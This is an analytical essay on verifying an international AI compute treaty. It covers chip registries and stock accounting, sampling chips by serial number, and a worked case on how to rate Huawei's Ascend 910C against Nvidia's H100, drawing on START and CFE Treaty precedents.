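New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounting that nuclear inspectors use for uranium and plutonium. The basic sum is

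expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips exported − chips destroyed

Suppose a country declares 500,000 H100s in January. During the year it receives 120,000, exports 10,000 and destroys 15,000 under supervision, so it should have 595,000 in December. If it declares 588,000, it has to explain what happened to 7,000 chips with a combined rating of about 111 million TPP.

But if the country hid 20,000 chips in January, the sum will balance every year without revealing them. The opening declaration therefore deserves the most scrutiny, including through interviews, checks of sales records and rewards for whistleblowers.

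*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker (RAND) and colleagues, suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their lives. An inspector might take 150 serial numbers from a factory's records and ask to see those chips wherever they are now. If owners had diverted 20,000 out of 1 million chips, the sample would include at least one of the missing chips about 95 percent of the time. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could not explain a missing chip by claiming to have thrown it away.

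### Proposals for a chip register

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would make chips easier to count by gathering them in fewer places. Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16 H100-equivalent limit, move it to a declared site if necessary, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and links, with serial numbers where available. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days.

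The draft is much stricter than START about movements. A party would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. That could be a serious nuisance for a data centre, since an operator with 100,000 chips, 5 percent of which fail each year, has to replace about 14 a day. The draft makes an exception for safety or security emergencies, but ordinary repairs would need a standing allowance, perhaps with a weekly report.

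Smaller groups of chips do not have to be in the register. Parties would only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales that could lead to new clusters. This makes sense for the draft, which does not cap national holdings, but it would leave a large gap in a treaty that did. Ten thousand companies with 15 H100s each would hold a total of 150,000, more than the cap in the example.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that owners or data centre operators register all their AI chips with a central regulator and update the register whenever chips are sold. They think a government could set this up in less than a year. They also suggest registering data centres that have no AI chips but could hold them later, possibly with a threshold of 1 megawatt. START similarly required parties to report a new silo when digging began.

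Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven. They say one of the seven, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, also includes factory inspections and production tracking. But the eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), describes a central database of serial numbers, owners, transfers and places of use, so arguably all eight include a registry.

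It is harder to give one government reason to believe another's registry. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If Chinese companies report only to a Chinese regulator, the United States learns only what that regulator chooses to pass on, and China would have the same problem with American companies. Each side would need to see the other's individual registry entries and have the right to visit the sites, as START and the CFE Treaty provided.

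### Reports that companies already file

The November 2026 US rule on remote access requires some of the same information. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters can ship advanced chips without a licence to recipients in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling, if the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent. The exporters have to report to BIS by the first business day of the month after each transaction. A supplier that relies on the exception for recommendation systems has to tell BIS who the customer is and how much aggregate TPP the customer gets. Katten also advises data centres to track the computing power they give each customer against the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so some may soon have running totals in a unit a treaty could also use.

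Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of American origin to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. The rule doesn't cover chips that arrive and stay in the country. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures each year, but not which accelerators they have.

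The American and Malaysian rules record chip movements, and the European one records buildings and electricity. A government that combined both kinds of records could check parts of its companies' declarations, but it would still need a full count of the chips those companies already had.

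## A worked case: rating the H100 and the Ascend 910C

A declaration multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's rating. For the H100 and the Ascend 910C, the parties would mostly be negotiating how much a 910C counts if an H100 counts as 1. Published figures support values from 0.6 to 1.6.

### The published figures

NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a footnote in its data sheet gives the dense speeds as half those figures. A negotiator who missed the footnote would underrate the 910C by half relative to the H100.

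Huawei's figures come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on a system that links 384 of the chips. It lists 752 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second for the 910C, counting both of its dies. Another version of the paper describes the chip but omits that figure, which readers can still calculate from a test result. In the test, a chip processed 5,655 tokens per second, or 3.76 tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of its 8-bit peak. Dividing 5,655 by 3.76 gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,504 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit figure.

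| | H100 SXM | Ascend 910C | 910C if H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion per second) | 989 | 752 | 0.76 |
| Dense 8-bit throughput (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 1,504 | 0.76 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 12,032 | 0.76 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 128 | 1.60 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 3.2 | 0.96 |

The TPP of 12,800 in earlier examples came from outside estimates, and Huawei's own figures put it 6 percent lower.

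Other sources give different speeds for the 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 780 trillion. TrendForce (2025) relayed reports of only 320 trillion, which would make the rating 0.32 and let a country with a cap of 1,000,000 H100s hold about 3.1 million 910Cs. The same reports put the chip's performance at 60 to 70 percent of an H100's, which is hard to reconcile with a third of the arithmetic speed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the fastest of five versions of the first-generation Ascend 910 could apparently reach 320 trillion, so the reported figure for the 910C was probably copied from the older chip.

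### Measured speed

The best-known measurement is the 60 percent that Tom's Hardware credited to researchers at DeepSeek. The article does not give the model they ran, the number format, the number of chips or the response time. It names one person, Yuchen Jin, as being from DeepSeek, but another Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*, lists him only among "AI industry figures". Qi, in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, traced the claim to an article on AGIHunt, a WeChat account. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* attributes the claim to DeepSeek reports that have since disappeared.

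Nobody can repeat a test without knowing its conditions, so treaty parties should give this number little weight. Even if the number was right, it was not the chip's maximum. Tom's Hardware also reported that hand-tuned code could make the 910C faster.

Huawei's paper has better results and describes how the engineers got them. They ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 910Cs and compared the speed with published H100 results from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models:

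| Stage | 910C (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Writing the answer | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |

Both ratios are well above the 0.76 that TPP gives, partly because of memory. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on arithmetic on Huawei's first-generation chips, reports that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Dividing the 910C's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives 235. When a job needs fewer than 235 operations per byte, memory limits the speed of both chips, but the H100 leaves a larger share of its arithmetic capacity unused.

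The links between chips probably help too. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on different chips, and then collects the results. With 256 processors, the collecting step took 149 millionths of a second on Huawei's system and 360 on a system of H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links. A rating from this test would therefore partly measure Huawei's network, and the same 910Cs might do worse in ordinary servers.

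There are other reasons for caution. Huawei wanted to sell the 910C, and its engineers did not run the H100s themselves. When writing answers, each 910C handled 96 requests at once, while each H100 handled 128. The ratio also depends heavily on which published result is used for comparison. For reading prompts, the 910C's ratio is 0.72 against an H800 test under nearly ideal conditions and 1.40 against DeepSeek's everyday service on H800s.

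Response time can matter even more. The 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second when each user could wait up to 50 milliseconds for the next token, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. Performance also depends on software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) notes that the Ascend edition of vLLM, a popular serving program, has only some of the Nvidia edition's features, and that the gap varies by version.

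There seems to be no comparable measurement for training. In its article on the 60 percent claim, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese chips were unreliable in long training runs. It later reported, citing the Shenzhen city government, that a team led by Huawei had further trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 910Cs. If true, the claim shows that the chips can do such work, but not how fast.

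### How many 910Cs fit under the cap

If the cap is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and a 910C has the rating r, a country can hold 1,000,000 ÷ r of them:

| Basis of the rating | Rating | 910Cs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported DeepSeek test | 0.60 | 1,667,000 |
| Dense throughput or TPP | 0.76 | 1,315,000 |
| Huawei's test, writing answers | 0.89 | 1,118,000 |
| Huawei's test, reading prompts | 0.90 | 1,112,000 |
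| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 | 1,047,000 |
| Memory size | 1.60 | 625,000 |

The counts use the unrounded ratings. At a rating of 0.60, China's 1,667,000 chips would have as much TPP as 1.27 million H100s, while the United States could hold only 1 million H100s. At a rating of 1.60, the chips China could hold would have as much TPP as 475,000 H100s.

The parties could compromise on the geometric mean of throughput and bandwidth, which is 0.85 and allows 1,173,000 chips. But no particular job runs at that average speed, so each side could still point to jobs for which the rating was wrong.

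### An error of 10 percent

Suppose the 910C's true rating is 0.76 and China fills its cap with 910Cs:

| Rating in the treaty | 910Cs allowed | True total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.684 (10 percent too low) | 1,461,000 | 1,111,000 |
| 0.760 | 1,315,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.836 (10 percent too high) | 1,196,000 | 909,000 |

The low rating gives China an extra 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger. China can gain this legally by negotiating the rating down by 10 percent. To gain as much by cheating, it would have to hide 146,000 chips from inspectors.

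The effect is smaller if the chip makes up less of the total. If 910Cs take up 30 percent of the cap, the same error amounts to 33,000 H100-equivalents, and at 1 percent it amounts to only 1,100. Joint tests are therefore worthwhile for the few models that dominate each country's holdings. For the rest, a figure from the data sheet would probably be enough.

### What each side would argue

The United States would want a high rating for the 910C. China might claim that the 910C's 8-bit speed should not count because the chip lacks the 8-bit format that the H100 uses. The United States could answer by quoting Huawei's own paper, which reports that DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate with the 910C's 8-bit whole numbers as in DeepSeek's official service. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 90.8 percent on the 910C and 91.1 percent in the official service.

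China would want a low rating for the 910C and could cite the 60 percent figure, the gaps in Ascend software and the doubts about long training runs. Huawei would then be arguing that its chip is worse than its engineers had claimed.

Both sides would also be thinking about newer chips. Nvidia's customers already use the B300 and Rubin. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025 as the first of three new series. A card with one version, the 950PR, went on sale in March 2026, and the faster 950DT was due by the end of that year. Huawei was still deploying the 910C, and by September 2026 it had installed more than 1,000 systems with up to 384 of the chips each.

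| Basis (H100 = 1) | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 0.76 | 0.55 | 3.41 |
| Dense 8-bit throughput | 0.76 | 0.52 | 2.27 |
| Memory size | 1.60 | 1.80 | 3.60 |

The choice between the first two rows hardly matters to an owner of 910Cs, but an owner of B300s could hold 293,000 under the TPP rating and 440,000 under the 8-bit rating. The United States would therefore prefer 8-bit throughput, and China would prefer TPP.

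The 950DT would count for 27 percent less than the older 910C on TPP, although it reads its memory 25 percent faster and can use 4-bit numbers. By replacing 910Cs with 950DTs, China could fit more chips under its cap, each with more memory. American negotiators would have a good reason to ask for a separate limit on memory, and they could accept one fairly easily, because moving from TPP to memory size cuts the number of B300s allowed by only 5 percent but the number of 910Cs by more than half.

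The two governments might trade one rating against another. For example, China could accept 0.80 for the 910C if the United States accepted 3.41 for the B300. Technical experts would dislike this, but START's bomber ratings were also a political bargain.

### One dispute from start to finish

This case is invented, except for the 910C's peak speed and the default rating. The parties rate chips by how fast they multiply large tables of 16-bit numbers. China declares 1.2 million 910Cs under a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents.

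| Stage | Rating of the 910C | China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Default for a chip without data | 3.41 | 4,095,000 |
| Calculated from Huawei's design data | 0.76 | 912,000 |
| Joint test | 0.80 | 960,000 |
| Revision two years later | 0.85 | 1,020,000 |

The default rating is the highest of any declared chip, in this case the B300's. Applying it to the Ascend 910C would put China at four times its cap, so China immediately supplies Huawei's design data, and the 910C's rating drops to 0.76.

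China thinks that is still too high and asks for a joint test. The H100 reaches 800 trillion operations per second. The 910C reaches 560 trillion with Huawei's software and 640 trillion with a program that the American team has written. Under the rule that the faster valid result counts, the rating is 640 ÷ 800 = 0.80, and China has made its position worse by asking. (Huawei's result would not have counted anyway, because it is below the floor of 80 percent of the chip's peak, or about 602 trillion.)

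Two years later, a Chinese cloud company publishes a run at 680 trillion. The United States takes the result to the consultative commission and asks for a rating of 0.85. China replies that the company used exceptionally good chips and cooling. The two sides repeat the run on randomly chosen chips and get 680 trillion again. The 0.85 rating puts China 20,000 H100-equivalents over its cap, although it has bought no chips since its declaration.

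However, the ratio also depends on the H100's speed, which can change. If American engineers have meanwhile raised that speed from 800 to 850 trillion operations per second, the new ratio is 680 ÷ 850 = 0.80, and the 910C's rating does not change. China would gain from every improvement to the H100's software, and the United States would have a reason to keep such improvements secret. The parties could avoid this by defining one H100-equivalent as 800 trillion operations per second on the agreed test, regardless of how H100s perform later. The improved H100 would then count as 1.06 H100-equivalents.

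### The commissions of START and the CFE Treaty

START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission held confidential sessions in Geneva, and any party could request a meeting about compliance. The commission had no judge and no majority vote, so it could settle a question only if the parties agreed. The parties could also use it to make technical changes to the treaty's protocols without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect anyone's substantive rights or duties. Raising the rating of a chip already in service would almost certainly affect those rights or duties.

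The negotiators left some counting questions to the commission from the start. These included the 40-percent rule for new front sections and, according to the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, when a converted mobile launcher began to count as a launcher for its new type of missile.

The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group met in Vienna. Any party could put any treaty issue on the agenda, and the group decided by consensus, meaning that no party objected. The group was also responsible for updating the lists of types, but the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* set no deadline for finishing an update.

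The group's first big dispute was over which weapons counted. Around the time it signed the treaty in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved three army divisions to its navy as coastal defence forces. It then claimed that the limits did not cover these divisions' weapons or those of its marines, because they belonged to the navy. The claim applied to more than 3,700 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. The other signatories answered that such weapons counted under the treaty whichever service owned them, and Western governments delayed ratification.

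The American and Soviet foreign ministers reached a deal in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and the parties accepted it in Vienna two weeks later. In a separate binding statement, the Soviet Union agreed in effect to stay within its limits with the disputed weapons included. Ministers had to settle the dispute, and they had leverage because the treaty was not yet in force. A country that had already cut its forces would have had less to bargain with.

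A dispute under START lasted much longer. When inspectors counted the reentry vehicles on a missile, the host country could cover them to hide their design. The United States complained that some Russian covers were so large that its inspectors could not be sure a missile carried no more warheads than its attributed number. The issue was still before the commission in 2005. The State Department later reported that a number of old compliance issues remained unresolved when START expired in 2009.

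If a commission needs everyone's agreement, the rating that applies during a dispute may matter more than the commission itself. In the invented case, China would gain from delay if the 910C stayed at 0.80 until both sides agreed to change it. If the American figure applied at once, the United States could exaggerate it to force China to switch off chips. A better rule might give the owner 90 days to host a new test. The old rating would stand during that time, and the challenger's figure would apply only if the test confirmed it or the owner refused to host one.

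Having few parties would help. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues give control of the agreement to an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. They keep the number of parties needed to change the agreement small so that it can adapt quickly. The two governments could still deadlock, but no third country could block a new rating that both want.

### Chips already held

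In the invented case, China's lawyers could argue that the country bought its 1.2 million chips in good faith at 0.80, and that 0.85 should apply only to later purchases. This would give identical chips two ratings. China would have 40,000 H100-equivalents left under its cap, enough for 47,000 more 910Cs at the new rating. If it bought them, its true total would be 1,060,000, and it could stay there until the old chips wore out.

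The precedents only partly apply. START's downloading rule and the CFE Treaty's MT-LB rule both let equipment already in service count differently once its owner had altered it. The CFE parties even allowed the work on MT-LBs outside the official sites for destroying and converting equipment. But the 910C in this case has not changed, and the parties have learned that it is faster than they thought.

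Applying the new rating to every 910C seems the better rule, with time to adjust.

The United States would also have to retire chips if a new test raised the B300's rating, so both sides would have reason to want that time.

The transition could follow the model of START, which lowered the limit on attributed warheads in three steps, to 9,150 after 36 months, 7,950 after 60 and 6,000 after 84. Chips age much faster than missiles, so a year might be enough. During that year, China could not add any accelerators, and by the end it would have to retire about 23,500 of its 910Cs or an equivalent number of other chips. The commission would treat the excess as a violation only if China missed the deadline. An owner that had hidden the chip's speed, for example by using special firmware during the joint test, should get no grace period.

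Reductions need more care. If a later test cut the 910C's rating from 0.80 to 0.75, China's 1.2 million chips would count as 900,000, and it could buy another 133,000. If the lower rating then turned out to be wrong, China would have to give up those chips, which it would probably resist. The parties should therefore lower a rating only when both agree, and only after a test in which the other side had a chance to write faster software.
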